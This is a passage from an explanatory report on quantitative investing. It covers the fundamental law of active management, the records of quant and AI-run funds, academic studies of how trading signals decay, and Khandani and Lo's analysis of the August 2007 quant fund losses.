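or 1.5% of the stake. The standard deviation of a single bet is almost exactly $1, so one bet is close to pure chance. After N independent bets, the expected profit is 0.015 × N dollars, but the standard deviation is only √N dollars, because wins and losses partly cancel out. After 10,000 bets the trader expects to be $150 ahead with a standard deviation of $100. The result stands 1.5 standard deviations above zero, and the trader still has about a 7% chance of having lost money. After a million bets the expected profit is $15,000 and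 the standard deviation is $1,000, so it stands 15 standard deviations above zero and a loss is practically impossible.

Trading costs can also easily take most of the edge. If each bet wins or loses 1% of the amount invested, a 1.5% edge yields an average profit of 1.5 basis points, and trading costs of 1 basis point would take two-thirds of it. Estimating those costs accurately is therefore nearly as valuable as the forecast.

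Richard Grinold gave the general rule in 1989, and investors call it the fundamental law of active management:

information ratio = forecast skill × √(number of independent bets per year)

The information ratio is a fund's alpha divided by the volatility of that alpha, and is closely related to the Sharpe ratio. Forecast skill is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. For even bets with a 50.75% win rate, it is 0.015. A trader with this skill needs (2/0.015)², or about 18,000, independent bets a year to get an information ratio of 2, about what Medallion achieved. With 100 bets a year, the ratio is only 0.15.

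The difficult part is making the bets independent. If every pair among a million bets has a correlation of just 0.0001, their total is as risky as that of about 9,900 independent bets of the same combined size, and the result is 1.5 standard deviations above zero instead of 15. Such a small correlation would be very hard to detect beforehand. A fund can believe it has a million independent bets when it effectively has far fewer, and it may find this out only when many of them lose together.

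A single large decision is only one bet, so the square root of the number of bets is one and does not multiply the forecaster's skill. A forecaster with Mercer's win rate who staked everything on one trade would lose 49.25% of the time. To reach an information ratio of 1 with four decisions a year, a trader would need a forecast skill of 0.5, which means being right about 75% of the time. With one decision a year, the trader would have to be right practically every time. These figures are rough because the law is an approximation that works best when skill is small. Medallion could have made its $104 billion without any good large decisions, though its models or staff might be capable of them.

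### Quantitative funds against human-run funds

Medallion is an extreme case, and ordinary quantitative funds have done about as well as funds run by people. Campbell Harvey and colleagues compared the two groups in *Man vs. Machine* (2017), using hedge fund returns from 1996 to 2014. After adjusting for volatility and known market exposures, they found that the two performed similarly overall. Among macro funds, which bet on currencies, interest rates and whole markets, the quantitative ones did better. Several of the researchers worked for Man Group, which sells quantitative funds, and they wrote partly to answer investors who avoided such funds on principle. However, their overall finding of rough equality does little to promote those funds.

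Simona Abis used machine learning to classify American stock mutual funds as quantitative or human-run, based on how their prospectuses described the investment process. Quantitative funds held more stocks and focused on picking stocks in good times and bad, while human managers switched between picking stocks and timing the market as conditions changed. Abis interprets this to mean that computers can process more information than people but are less flexible in how they use it. This difference is more relevant to strategic competence than the funds' returns are, because it concerns whether a trader revises its approach. However, the study covers fixed models in mutual funds, and its findings may not hold for newer systems.

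Quantitative hedge funds returned an average of 7.7% in 2025, less than the average hedge fund, according to Business Insider's *Renaissance, Schonfeld, and Engineers Gate stung in a shaky start for quants* (2026). The S&P 500 rose 16.4% that year. Figures published by the bank UBS show that an index of systematic macro funds lost 0.65%, while macro funds as a whole gained 7.16%. One year of returns is weak evidence about skill, and results varied widely between funds. Two funds at AQR gained 24.4% and 19.6%, while Winton, another established quantitative manager, gained 7.4%.

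D.E. Shaw, a firm best known for quantitative investing, has one of the better long-term records among firms that have accepted outside money. Its largest fund has returned 12.9% a year after fees since 2001, and its Oculus fund 14.4% a year since 2004, as Bhandari and Mackenzie (2026) reported for Reuters. The firm managed a record $125 billion in late 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *DE Shaw assets hit $125bn as quant giant expands AI capabilities*. Both funds combine many strategies, so it is hard to say how much of the return came from the models.

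### Funds that describe themselves as AI-run

The label "AI-run" covers anything from a standard statistical model to a language model that suggests trades. The first well-known AI-run exchange-traded fund (ticker AIEQ) opened in 2017 and used IBM's Watson to choose American shares. It fell well behind the S&P 500 over the following seven years. Watson belonged to an older generation of AI, so this result is weak evidence about what current models could do.

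The most serious recent attempt is the AIA Labs fund at Bridgewater, a hedge fund firm with about $92 billion. The fund uses machine learning as the main basis for its decisions and has raised more than $5 billion. It gained 11% in 2025, more than the average macro fund but far less than the 34% gained by Bridgewater's own flagship, Pure Alpha II (Kumar, 2026, *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw among top hedge fund gainers of 2025*). One year's results don't show that Pure Alpha II is the better fund. It averaged less than 3% a year from 2012 to 2024, so its 2025 return alone gives a badly misleading picture of its record, and the same could be true of AIA Labs.

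In 2025, Man Group announced AlphaGPT, a language-model system that proposes trading signals, writes the code for them and runs backtests. People review the results before the firm trades on them. Signals produced this way go into existing funds, so it is difficult to credit any part of the funds' returns to the language model.

People in the industry doubt how much AI can do without them. Chris Taylor, a partner at a London quantitative trading firm, said in Hedgeweek's *No, AI isn't lowering the barrier to entry for quant hedge funds* (November 2026) that AI agents can't generate good trade ideas. Taylor said this is because language models learn from public text, which contains a lot of bad research on alpha and little or none of the good research, since firms keep that secret. Taylor also said that signals developed with AI tend to improve backtests far more than live trading, even when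 researchers take strict precautions. Amadeo Alentorn, who leads a $30 billion quantitative business at Jupiter Asset Management, pointed instead to the data Jupiter has collected live for 20 years, including records of its own trading costs that no newcomer can buy.

These are informed opinions, but both speakers work at established firms, which benefit if investors believe that newcomers can't catch up. A firm whose AI did find good trades by itself would also have strong reason to keep it secret. Taylor's point about secret research may hold up longest, because a more capable model would still lack that data, though it wouldn't apply to a model that a large fund trained on its own archives.

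### Luck, missing funds and human work

Funds usually choose whether to report to the databases that researchers use, and those that fail stop reporting. If half of a group of funds gain 10% and half lose 10%, the true average is zero, but a database without the losing funds shows a 10% gain. Press reports can have a similar bias. All 33 hedge funds in Kumar's table of 2025 returns made money, in a year when the index of systematic macro funds fell. Much of this news also comes from unnamed people who may have reasons to pass on good results.

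With enough funds, some will build impressive records by luck. Among 10,000 funds with no skill and an even chance of a gain each year, about 312 would gain five years in a row. But luck can't plausibly explain Medallion's record. Such a fund would have about a 1 in 67 million chance of gaining in at least 30 of 31 years, and the size of Medallion's gains makes luck even less likely. Luck remains a plausible explanation for the results of a fund with a short public record, like AIA Labs.

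Even when a fund's returns reflect real skill, they don't show how much of it belongs to the machines and how much to the staff. Renaissance has about 300 employees, of whom 90 have PhDs in mathematics, physics, computer science or related fields. Its rivals are still hiring, and quantitative firms pay new machine-learning PhDs $450,000 to $650,000 in the first year, and sometimes as much as $800,000, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* (October 2026). Qube Research & Technologies sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

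Firms would hardly pay researchers this much if their models could find new strategies unaided, so as of late 2026 the human share of the work was probably still large. Pay doesn't measure that share, though, because when funds compete closely, a researcher who improves a forecast only slightly can be worth millions to a fund, even if the machine does nearly everything else. To measure the human share, a firm would have to stop all research on a live fund and see how quickly returns fell, which would cost the owners a great deal of money.

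## Statistical studies of how trading signals fade

Finance researchers publish exact formulas for choosing stocks, and anyone can calculate how a formula would have performed in later years. These calculations show how trading rules perform when nobody updates them. They measure alpha decay, the shrinking of a signal's alpha over time. A signal is a number that predicts which stocks will do better than others, such as a company's profits relative to its share price. Researchers also call signals anomalies, predictors or factors.

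### How researchers test a signal

One well-known signal is momentum, a stock's return over roughly the past year. To test it on 1,000 stocks, a researcher ranks them by momentum each month, then simulates buying the top 200 and selling short the same dollar amount of the bottom 200. If the top group gains 1.3% the next month and the bottom group gains 0.7%, the long-short return is 0.6%. Most of the market's movement cancels out of this return, and the researcher subtracts the effect of any remaining market exposure to get the alpha.

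The researcher then checks whether the average could be luck by calculating a t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error. If the average is 0.6% a month over 324 months, and the monthly returns have a standard deviation of 3%, then

t = 0.6 / (3 / √324) = 3.6

Researchers have traditionally accepted signals with a t-statistic above 2, because a worthless signal would produce a t-statistic above 2 or below -2 only about 5% of the time. Most of these tests ignore trading costs.

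### Returns before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, rebuilt 97 signals from 80 peer-reviewed studies and followed them until 2013. The signals all used public data, and the original studies had all reported statistically significant results. For each signal, they simulated buying the best fifth of stocks and selling short the worst fifth, and compared the returns in three periods.

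| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Fall since the original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The falls come from a regression that compares each signal with its own earlier record. The simple averages in the table would give falls of 31% and 55%.

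McLean and Pontiff use the middle period, after the original data end but before publication, to separate luck from learning. A pattern that existed only by luck should stop working as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has read about it. Traders mostly have to hear of a real pattern before they can exploit it. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at most 26 percentage points of the fall to luck and at least the other 32 points to traders who learned from the research. The 26 points are an upper limit because some traders see drafts before publication.

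Trading also became cheaper and hedge funds grew over these decades, which might have reduced returns on all the signals regardless of publication. To allow for this, McLean and Pontiff compared signals with one another within the same month. Returns were still 53% lower after publication.

They also found evidence of the trading itself. Short sellers already favoured the stocks that the signals marked as bad, and after publication the gap in short selling between the bad and good groups roughly tripled. The number of shares traded in the affected stocks rose by about 19%. Returns fell most for the signals that had looked most profitable, and stayed higher where the stocks were expensive or risky to trade. A signal's returns tended to move with those of other unpublished signals until it was published, and then with those of other published ones. This shift is an early sign of crowding, as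 one would expect if the same funds were trading all the published signals.

Returns fell gradually. McLean and Pontiff found no decline in the first 12 months after the original sample ended, which is hard to explain if most of the original return was luck. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) develops this argument, estimating that returns fell by about 25% three years after the sample ended, 40% after five years and 50% after ten. Any return due to luck should disappear within months, so luck can explain at most the first 25%.

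A fund whose signals faded at this pace would need new signals worth roughly 7% to 10% of the existing total every year to keep its returns level. The pace also means that other traders were slow to use published signals. Although the exact formula and the evidence for it were in a journal, about 40% of the original return in McLean and Pontiff's data remained more than five years after publication, before trading costs.

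### Luck, learning and national borders

Luck may explain more of the original results than McLean and Pontiff's design implies. If researchers test 1,000 worthless signals, about 46 will pass the usual standard by chance, and journals rarely publish the other 954. In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu catalogued 316 signals and argued that a new one should have a t-statistic above 3, which only about 3 in 1,000 worthless signals would reach. Of 296 published signals that had passed the usual standard, they counted between 80 and 158 as false discoveries, depending on the statistical correction.

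Harvey and his colleagues concluded that most claimed findings in the field are probably false. But only the Bonferroni correction classifies more than half of the 296 findings as false, and they call it too stringent. Their better argument is that nobody knows how many failed signals researchers tested and never wrote up, so the right threshold may be even higher than 3.

In *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, Chen (2021) objects that studies proposing a stricter standard of significance treat "insignificant" as "false". A signal with a t-statistic of 2.5 fails the stricter standard, so the evidence for it is weak, but it may still be real. Chen calculated several upper limits on the share of false findings, most of which imply that at least 75% of the findings are true. The tightest implies at least 91%.

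*Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) is the most extensive defence of the published signals. In an earlier replication project, only 35% of signals still gave significant returns. Jensen and his colleagues studied 153 signals, using a longer sample and slightly different portfolios, and found that 56% did. Leaving out signals that were not significant in the original studies raised the figure to 61%, and measuring alpha instead of raw return raised it to 82%.

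The change to alpha matters most for signals such as low beta, which buys stocks that move less than the market and sells short stocks that move more. With equal dollar amounts on each side, such a portfolio loses when the market rises, so its raw return can be near zero even when its alpha is positive. Alpha is the right measure for the question in these studies, so the change seems justified. The rate stayed at 82% under a statistical model that starts with every alpha at zero and lets evidence from similar signals count in a signal's favour. It was also 82% with data from 93 countries.

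Kelly and Pedersen work at the quantitative firm AQR, so they have an interest in the answer. Their result also allows for a great deal of decay, because they count a signal as replicated if its average return over the whole period is reliably above zero, and profits from the 1980s can be enough to pass that test. They argue that some decline after publication is normal, because the best estimate of any alpha lies between zero and the measured figure. The actual decline was somewhat larger than their model predicted, and they say that either traders or data mining (searching past data until something looks significant) could explain the difference.

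Foreign markets provide another test, because a pattern that arose by luck in American data shouldn't work elsewhere. *Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2018) followed 241 signals in 39 stock markets from 1980 to 2015. In the major foreign markets, returns after the original studies' sample periods were about two-thirds as large as the original American returns, so most of the signals can't be flukes. But the United States was the only one of the 39 markets where returns fell reliably after publication, and the drop there was 62%.

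Jacobs and Müller infer that traders removed the profits in the US and that barriers to trading protected them abroad. Among the largest stocks, they sometimes found that profits declined in major foreign markets too, which supports this explanation. It is still odd that a journal article would prompt such a strong reaction from professional traders in the US and such a weak one in other rich countries with large, open stock markets. If the explanation is right, opponents adapt only where barriers are low enough to make adapting worthwhile.

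Jacobs and Müller also discuss a result that contradicts theirs. Linnainmaa and Roberts studied 36 signals based on company accounts and found that alpha was about 60% lower both before and after the original sample period than during it. Traders in the earlier period couldn't have learned from research that hadn't been written yet, so luck seems to explain much more of the drop for these signals.

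Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, compared signals to try to tell whether they fade because of trading or luck. Falck and Rej work at Capital Fund Management, a quantitative fund manager. Across the signals the three could reproduce, the Sharpe ratio fell by 43% after publication. Trading should cause the largest falls in signals that use big companies' shares, which are cheap to trade in quantity, while luck should cause the largest falls in signals with complicated formulas or results that depend on a few data points. The measures of luck explained 15% of the variation in the fall between signals, and the measures of trading added almost nothing.

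The year of publication was the best single predictor, explaining 30% of the variation. With each later year, the fall grew by about 5 percentage points. This fits both explanations, since researchers may have turned to flimsier signals after using up the good ones, and traders may have become quicker to copy what they read. The study is evidence against the simple explanation that traders read journals and compete the profits away. But its measures of trading are indirect, and the slow pace of the decline still suggests that luck wasn't the only cause.

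### What remains after trading costs

Most of these figures leave out trading costs. Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, accounted for these costs in 204 published signals. They charged each simulated trade half the bid–ask spread, the gap between the buying and selling prices, and allowed for less trading to save money.

Suppose a fund holds $100 million of shares and has sold another $100 million short, following a signal that performs like the average one in the data. In the original sample, the signal earns 68 basis points a month, or $680,000. If the fund has to replace a quarter of each side every month to keep up with the signal, its purchases and sales total $100 million, and a half-spread of 24 basis points costs it $240,000. That leaves $440,000 a month, or 5.3% a year.

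If other traders learn of the signal and the return before costs halves to $340,000, the fund still has to make the same trades at the same cost, so its profit falls by more than 75%, to about $100,000. Chen and Velikov estimate a profit after publication of 9 basis points, or $90,000, and 4 basis points, or $40,000, for the years after 2005, when electronic trading was well established. They didn't include the fees for borrowing shares to sell short, which average roughly 10 to 20 basis points a month. Those fees would come to $100,000 to $200,000 on this fund's short positions, so the strategy would lose money even before its own orders moved prices.

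Picking the best signals hardly helps. A signal better than 90% of the others earned 127 basis points a month in its original sample, but only about 6 after costs in recent years, once it had been published. Combining many signals worked better, but the return after costs fell from about 180 basis points before 2006 to around 20 afterwards. Chen and Velikov suggest that some opportunities may remain, citing a more flexible model that earned 210 basis points a month after costs from 1991 to 2014, although it had to trade in very small companies, where a large fund could invest little.

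These costs may explain why published signals never fade completely. *Out of Sample Alphas* (2025) lists three common explanations: trading costs, hidden risks, and obstacles that stop investors from trading. If exploiting the remaining mispricing costs about as much as it earns, traders have no reason to remove it. Grossman and Stiglitz reached a similar conclusion about the cost of research.

### Signals found by machine learning

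The published signals are mostly simple formulas that people thought of one at a time. With machine learning, researchers can combine hundreds of them and look for interactions, such as momentum that works only among small companies. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020) compared several kinds of model on US stocks. Decision trees and neural networks did best, in some cases doubling the performance of leading regression-based strategies.

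According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, an ordinary linear model with more than 900 predictors fitted so much noise that its forecasts on new data were worse than no forecast at all. A linear model with penalties for complexity explained about 0.26% of the variation in monthly stock returns, and trees and neural networks explained about 0.33% to 0.40%. An R² of 0.40% corresponds very roughly to a correlation of 0.06 between forecasts and outcomes. That is tiny for any one stock, but by Grinold's law it can be worth a lot across thousands of stocks if the bets are reasonably independent.

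However, all the models that Gu and colleagues tested relied mainly on the same signals, which were versions of momentum, liquidity and volatility. Researchers already knew about these signals, so the advance was in combining them. The list of predictors also builds in some hindsight, because a simulated trader in 1990 can use signals that researchers identified only later. Models that start from thousands of unselected accounting signals still make money in backtests, but considerably less.

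In *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, Avramov, Cheng and Metzker found that much of the profit from machine-learning trading models came from stocks that are hard to trade and from periods when the market was volatile. When they excluded the smallest companies, risk-adjusted returns fell by 62%, finews.asia reported. Excluding financially distressed companies also reduced profits considerably. Realistic trading costs reduced them further, because the models changed positions often and took extreme ones.

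But some of the profit survived. The models still made money on the stocks they bought, which avoids the difficulty of short selling, and they remained profitable in recent years, when most of the simple published signals earned little. They also identified stocks that were mispriced in ways consistent with most of the known signals. This is reasonable evidence that machine learning extracts more from known information than the older formulas do, but weaker evidence that the advantage will last, since competing funds can use the same methods and erode it.

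Researchers also disagree about how large these models should be. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that forecasts can keep improving as a model gains parameters, even when it has far more parameters than observations. In one test, they fitted models with up to 12,000 parameters to 12 months of data, and the models timed the US stock market well in later months. Stefan Nagel replied in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025) that such a model can only average those 12 monthly returns, giving more weight to months that resemble the present. The most recent months are usually most like the present, so in practice the model buys after the market has risen.

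Nagel then applied the method to artificial data in which rises tended to reverse. The method still bought after rises, and did badly. This is a strong objection to that particular test, since it suggests that the method made a profit because its design happened to suit the period, and that the model had learned nothing about markets. The objection doesn't affect the results of Gu and colleagues, who used far more data and forecast the returns of individual stocks.

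In the newest systems, language models write the signals. *Agentic Trading* notes that this automates the search but leaves the problem of telling a lasting pattern from a coincidence. Automation may even make the problem worse, because a system that tests 100,000 worthless signals will find about 270 with a t-statistic beyond 3. That threshold, which Harvey and his colleagues proposed for human researchers, would then be much too lenient.

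Evidence on how long these signals last is thin. *AlphaCrafter* (2026), which presents a trading system made of several language-model agents, tracked the correlation between signals and later returns, and found that signals from an earlier system, RD-Agent, became noticeably less accurate in later test periods. Restricting the search so that it fitted fewer accidental patterns seemed to help, as did regularly revising the collection of signals. Regular revision resembles what a strategically competent trader would have to do, but people designed the procedure and the results come from a backtest.

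*Adaptive Alpha Weighting with PPO* (2025) compared signals written by a language model with 50 made by people, using the same reinforcement-learning program to trade on both. The language model's signals did better for most of the five stocks tested, with Tencent as an exception, but five stocks are far too few to show that language models write better signals. The paper also didn't measure how quickly either group of signals faded.

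### Who adapted?

*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) found that trading signals from a crude computer search faded about as much as published ones. The computer formed about 29,000 ratios from items in company accounts, with no theory about which should matter. The researchers matched 200 published signals with ratios that had a t-statistic above 2 over the same years. After those years, the published signals kept 53% of their original return and the computer's ratios kept 51%.

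Brute-force search did impressively well, nearly matching a great deal of expert work. Using data only up to 1980, the computer found the same themes that researchers went on to publish, in some cases decades later. One was that companies that invest heavily or issue many new shares tend to have poor returns.

The cause of decay is also harder to identify, because most of these ratios never appeared in a journal, yet they faded at nearly the same speed as the published signals. Traders reading journals therefore can't fully explain the decay. Funds may have found the same ratios through their own searches. Or traders who read about one signal may have removed the profit from similar unpublished ones, since the published and unpublished signals share many themes.

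The timing of the decline is consistent with other causes. The ratios with the strongest returns from 1963 to 1980 lost none of that return on average over the next 24 years, but after 2004 their returns fell to about 40% of the original level. Chen and colleagues note that other researchers attribute the later fall both to the internet and to learning from academic publications. Electronic trading was also making it cheaper for everyone to act on such information at the time.

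Even where competition clearly reduced a signal's return, the return alone doesn't show who was competing. A quantitative fund may have added the formula to its models, or a human analyst may have started avoiding companies with doubtful accounts. The investors whose mistakes had made the signal profitable may have learned from them or run out of money. McLean and Pontiff's figures show that short sellers became more active, but not whether people or programs chose the trades.

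A signal can fade without any trader revising a plan. In Farmer's ecological model, traders never change strategy, but the growing amount of money behind a successful strategy is enough to erode its edge. A market made up entirely of such traders could produce the same decline as one full of clever opponents. A signal is also only one of a trader's plans, so the returns of a signal that has faded to nothing would look the same whether the firm using it went out of business or dropped it years earlier for a better one.

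## The August 2007 losses of quantitative funds

A fund whose signals are fading can keep its returns up for a while by borrowing more. By the summer of 2007, many quantitative funds were running similar market-neutral strategies with a lot of borrowed money. In the week of 6 August, some of the most consistently profitable funds suffered record losses, even though the US stock market rose on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday.

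*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) collects losses that the Wall Street Journal reported. A key fund at Renaissance had lost 8.7% so far that month. Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities fund was down 18% by 8 August, and the largest fund at Tykhe Capital was down about 20%. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30% in a week.

David Viniar, Goldman's chief financial officer, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed the bell curve that many risk models assume, even one such day would be unlikely in the age of the universe. Khandani and Lo point out that the estimate of volatility was therefore wrong. Either extreme returns are much more common than the bell curve implies, or volatility occasionally jumps.

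### A simulated fund

Lo, the economist behind the adaptive markets hypothesis, and Khandani had no access to the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy that buys yesterday's losers and sells short yesterday's winners. The amount it holds of each stock is

w_i = −(R_i − R_m) / N

where R_i is the stock's return yesterday, R_m is the average return of all the stocks, and N is the number of stocks. A negative w_i is a short position. Suppose that four stocks returned +3%, +1%, −1% and −3% yesterday, for an average of zero. For every $100 on each side, the strategy sells short $75 of the biggest riser and $25 of the other riser, and buys $75 of the biggest faller and $25 of the other faller. If each stock then reverses a tenth of its move, the strategy makes 50 cents. If each stock moves a further tenth in the same direction, the strategy loses 50 cents.

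The strategy usually makes money because people in a hurry to sell push prices too low, and it buys from them much as a market maker would. It loses when prices keep moving the same way for days, as they may when somebody is selling a very large portfolio. Khandani and Lo therefore used it to detect such sales.

Khandani and Lo ran the strategy on about 3,700 US stocks. Its average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006. The 1995 figure ignores the cost of trading thousands of stocks every day, so nobody could have earned it, but the decline is a clear case of alpha decay. To earn as much in 2006 as it had in 1998, the strategy would have needed leverage of almost 8. Leverage here counts both sides of the portfolio, so a fund with leverage of 8 owns $4 of shares and has sold short another $4 for every $1 of capital. Khandani and Lo's "unleveraged" fund has $1 on each side,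 so leverage of 8 multiplies its returns by four.

| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Simulated strategy, unleveraged | Simulated strategy, leverage of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

With leverage of 8, the strategy lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. Measured against its 2006 volatility, that loss was 7.6 standard deviations and Friday's gain was 11.4. The unleveraged returns for the week add up to −0.43%, so anyone who looked only at weekly figures would have noticed nothing unusual.

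### The unwind hypothesis

An unwind is the rapid closing of a large set of positions, which moves prices against everyone who holds the same positions. Under Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis, the week's losses began when one large seller, probably a fund or a bank's trading desk that had lost money on American mortgages, closed a market-neutral portfolio of shares. In their account, the seller needed cash or had to cut its risk, and shares were easier to sell than mortgage securities.

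To do this, it had to sell the shares it owned and buy back the shares it had sold short. Its selling lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its buying raised the prices of shares they had sold short. Those funds therefore lost on both sides of their portfolios, even though the market as a whole hardly moved. When their losses reached limits that they or their lenders had set, they closed some of their own positions. Because they held similar shares, this moved prices further in the same direction.

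Suppose that two funds, A and B, each have $100 million of capital and leverage of 8. Their portfolios are identical, with $400 million of shares owned and $400 million of other shares sold short. A's owner needs cash and closes A's entire portfolio, which pushes the shares the funds owned down 1% and the shares they had sold short up 1%. B loses $4 million on each side, or 8% of its capital in total, without trading.

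B still has $800 million of positions but only $92 million of capital, so its leverage has risen to 8.7. If its lender limits leverage to 8, B has to cut its positions to $736 million, closing $32 million on each side. With the same price impact per dollar, this moves prices by another 0.08% and costs B about $0.6 million. With only two funds, the process soon dies out.

Suppose that 20 funds are in B's position. Together they close $640 million on each side, and prices move another 1.6%. Each fund loses almost $12 million, more than it lost from A's sale, and has to sell again. If the 20 funds had leverage of 4 instead, each would lose $4 million from A's sale and then about $1.5 million from the group's own sales, and later losses would keep shrinking. Halving leverage reduces the danger by much more than half, because a fund with less leverage loses less when prices move and has to sell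 less for each dollar it loses.

Khandani and Lo think the original sale took place on Tuesday and Wednesday, and that the other funds caused much of Thursday's loss by cutting their positions. By Friday the selling had either finished or attracted new buyers who noticed that prices were wrong.

Several features of the simulated returns support this account. The market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so the seller was probably not closing an ordinary portfolio of shares. The simulated strategy lost 8% to 9% in three days on several groups of mid-sized companies, compared with about 3.5% on the largest tenth of companies, and it made money on the smallest tenth. Such funds would be expected to trade mid-sized companies most, since the smallest stocks are hard to trade in quantity and the largest offer little profit. The rebound is the strongest evidence, because prices would not be expected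 to return to their earlier levels if investors had learned something bad about the companies.

The same simulated stock strategy also came through the crisis of August 1998 with little damage, making money on most days. Russia defaulted on its debt that month, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) and others had to close bond positions in a similar spiral. Khandani and Lo suggest three possible reasons for the difference: by 2007, more money was following such stock strategies, the funds were using more leverage, and more firms held both risky credit and stock portfolios, so losses on credit could force them to sell stocks.

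### Evidence from individual trades

In a follow-up with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) looked for traces of the selling in about 805 million trades in 1,500 US stocks from July to September 2007. They built long-short portfolios from the top and bottom tenths of stocks on five well-known signals. Three pick stocks that are cheap relative to book value, earnings or cash flow, and the other two are price momentum and earnings momentum.

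The portfolios of cheap stocks had been losing money since the start of July. From late July, stocks' rankings on the five signals also explained more of the differences in how heavily people traded them, reaching over 10% in early August, compared with less than 5% at any time before July. This is the closest the study comes to observing the unwind, because a fund closing a portfolio built from these signals would have to concentrate its trading on stocks with extreme rankings, while people trading on news about individual companies would have little reason to.

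Khandani and Lo used a faster version of their strategy to find out when the selling started. Every five minutes, it bought the tenth of stocks that had just done worst and sold short the tenth that had just done best. In late July it earned an average of about 4 to 7 basis points per trade, so a loss suggested that heavy selling or buying was making prices trend.

They identified a short unwind on 1 August, from about 10:45 to 11:30am. Portfolios of stocks that were cheap relative to book value and earnings suddenly fell, while the other three portfolios gained a little. A longer unwind began when the market opened on Monday 6 August and lasted until about 1pm. It was strongest among financial companies. For the first time in the data, the five-minute strategy lost money over a whole day when applied to all the stocks. On 8 August it lost an average of 19 basis points per trade.

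Khandani and Lo suspect that the losses grew so suddenly on 8 August because market makers withdrew. By 2007, high-frequency hedge funds did much of the market making in American shares. Unlike the exchanges' official market makers, they had no duty to keep trading, and two days of losses would have given them a reason to stop. With fewer traders willing to take the other side, the same amount of selling would have moved prices further. Khandani and Lo also note that, with one exception, the signals were no more closely related to trading on 8 and 9 August than earlier that week, so the unwind alone doesn't seem to explain the jump in losses.

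The timing of this withdrawal is uncertain. The later, peer-reviewed version of the study, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, still gives 8 August in its abstract, but its main text says market makers probably cut back from 10 August, when the price impact of trades rose sharply. If 10 August is right, the withdrawal came after the worst losses and can't have caused them.

### How much of this is established

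Prices, trading volumes and the reported losses of several funds are on record. Nobody has published the trading records of the fund that supposedly sold first, so its existence, its need for cash and its mortgage losses are inferences. Khandani and Lo call their conclusions "indirect, tentative, and speculative".

They also offer an alternative in which nobody had to sell. Several managers may have chosen at the start of August to borrow less because of the trouble in credit markets, without realising how many others held the same positions. Once their sales had moved prices, the losses would have spread in the same way. The price data can't show whether the first sales were forced, but the two versions differ only in how the selling began.

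A more serious rival explanation is that the funds' forecasts had stopped working. The rebound makes this unlikely for August, because by the close on Monday 13 August all five signal portfolios were within 2% of their value on the morning of 8 August. The evidence for an unwind in July is weaker, because companies with cheap stocks are often in financial distress, and their stocks could be expected to fall as credit became scarce, whoever owned them.

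Participants gave similar explanations at the time. As early as 9 August, Matthew Rothman, an analyst at Lehman Brothers, attributed the losses to funds cutting their leverage. In a statement on 13 August, Goldman Sachs (2007) blamed "overlapping trades", higher volatility and higher correlations for the trouble at its quantitative funds. Its asset management arm also found signs of the same unwind in Japan, Britain and the rest of Europe. All of these participants, as well as Lo, who was chief scientific officer of an investment firm, had some interest in an explanation that didn't fault the forecasting models. But the rebound is visible in public prices, so this part of the case doesn't depend on trusting them.

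Cont and Wagalath's *Fire sales forensics* (2012) developed a way to estimate the size of a forced sale from its effects on the volatility and correlations of prices, and used August 2007 as one of its examples. A method like this can show that somebody was probably selling a large portfolio, but not who or why.

### Those who held on and those who sold

Suppose three funds each started the week with $100 and followed the simulated strategy with leverage of 8. The fund that kept its leverage at 8 all week would have ended with about $94. A fund that halved its positions at Thursday's close would have ended with about $85, and one that closed everything would have ended with $76. These figures leave out the cost of selling, which would have been high that week.

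Traders with spare capital could do much better. In the follow-up study, simulated positions opened at the close on 8 August gained 8.2% in five days without leverage, compared with a usual standard deviation of about 0.7%. Positions opened a day earlier lost 4.5% in two days before finishing 4.5% ahead. With leverage of 8, the temporary loss would have been 18%, and many funds' lenders would not have waited for the recovery. Khandani and Lo later said that real traders probably couldn't have earned returns this large.

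Goldman is a real example of a buyer during the unwind. Its Global Equity Opportunities fund fell 40% between 30 June and 10 August, according to Institutional Investor's *Dog days of alpha*. On 13 August, Goldman announced that it and outside investors were putting $3 billion into the fund, which then held about $3.6 billion. The fund's leverage would fall from 6 to 3.5, according to Risk.net's *Goldman Sachs acts to support troubled fund*.

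If these figures are comparable, the fund had about $22 billion of positions. The new money raised its capital to $6.6 billion, so the same positions were only about 3.3 times its capital. This let Goldman reduce the fund's leverage without selling more at low prices. A fund without a parent company that could supply capital would have had to sell more than 40% of its positions to get the same reduction.

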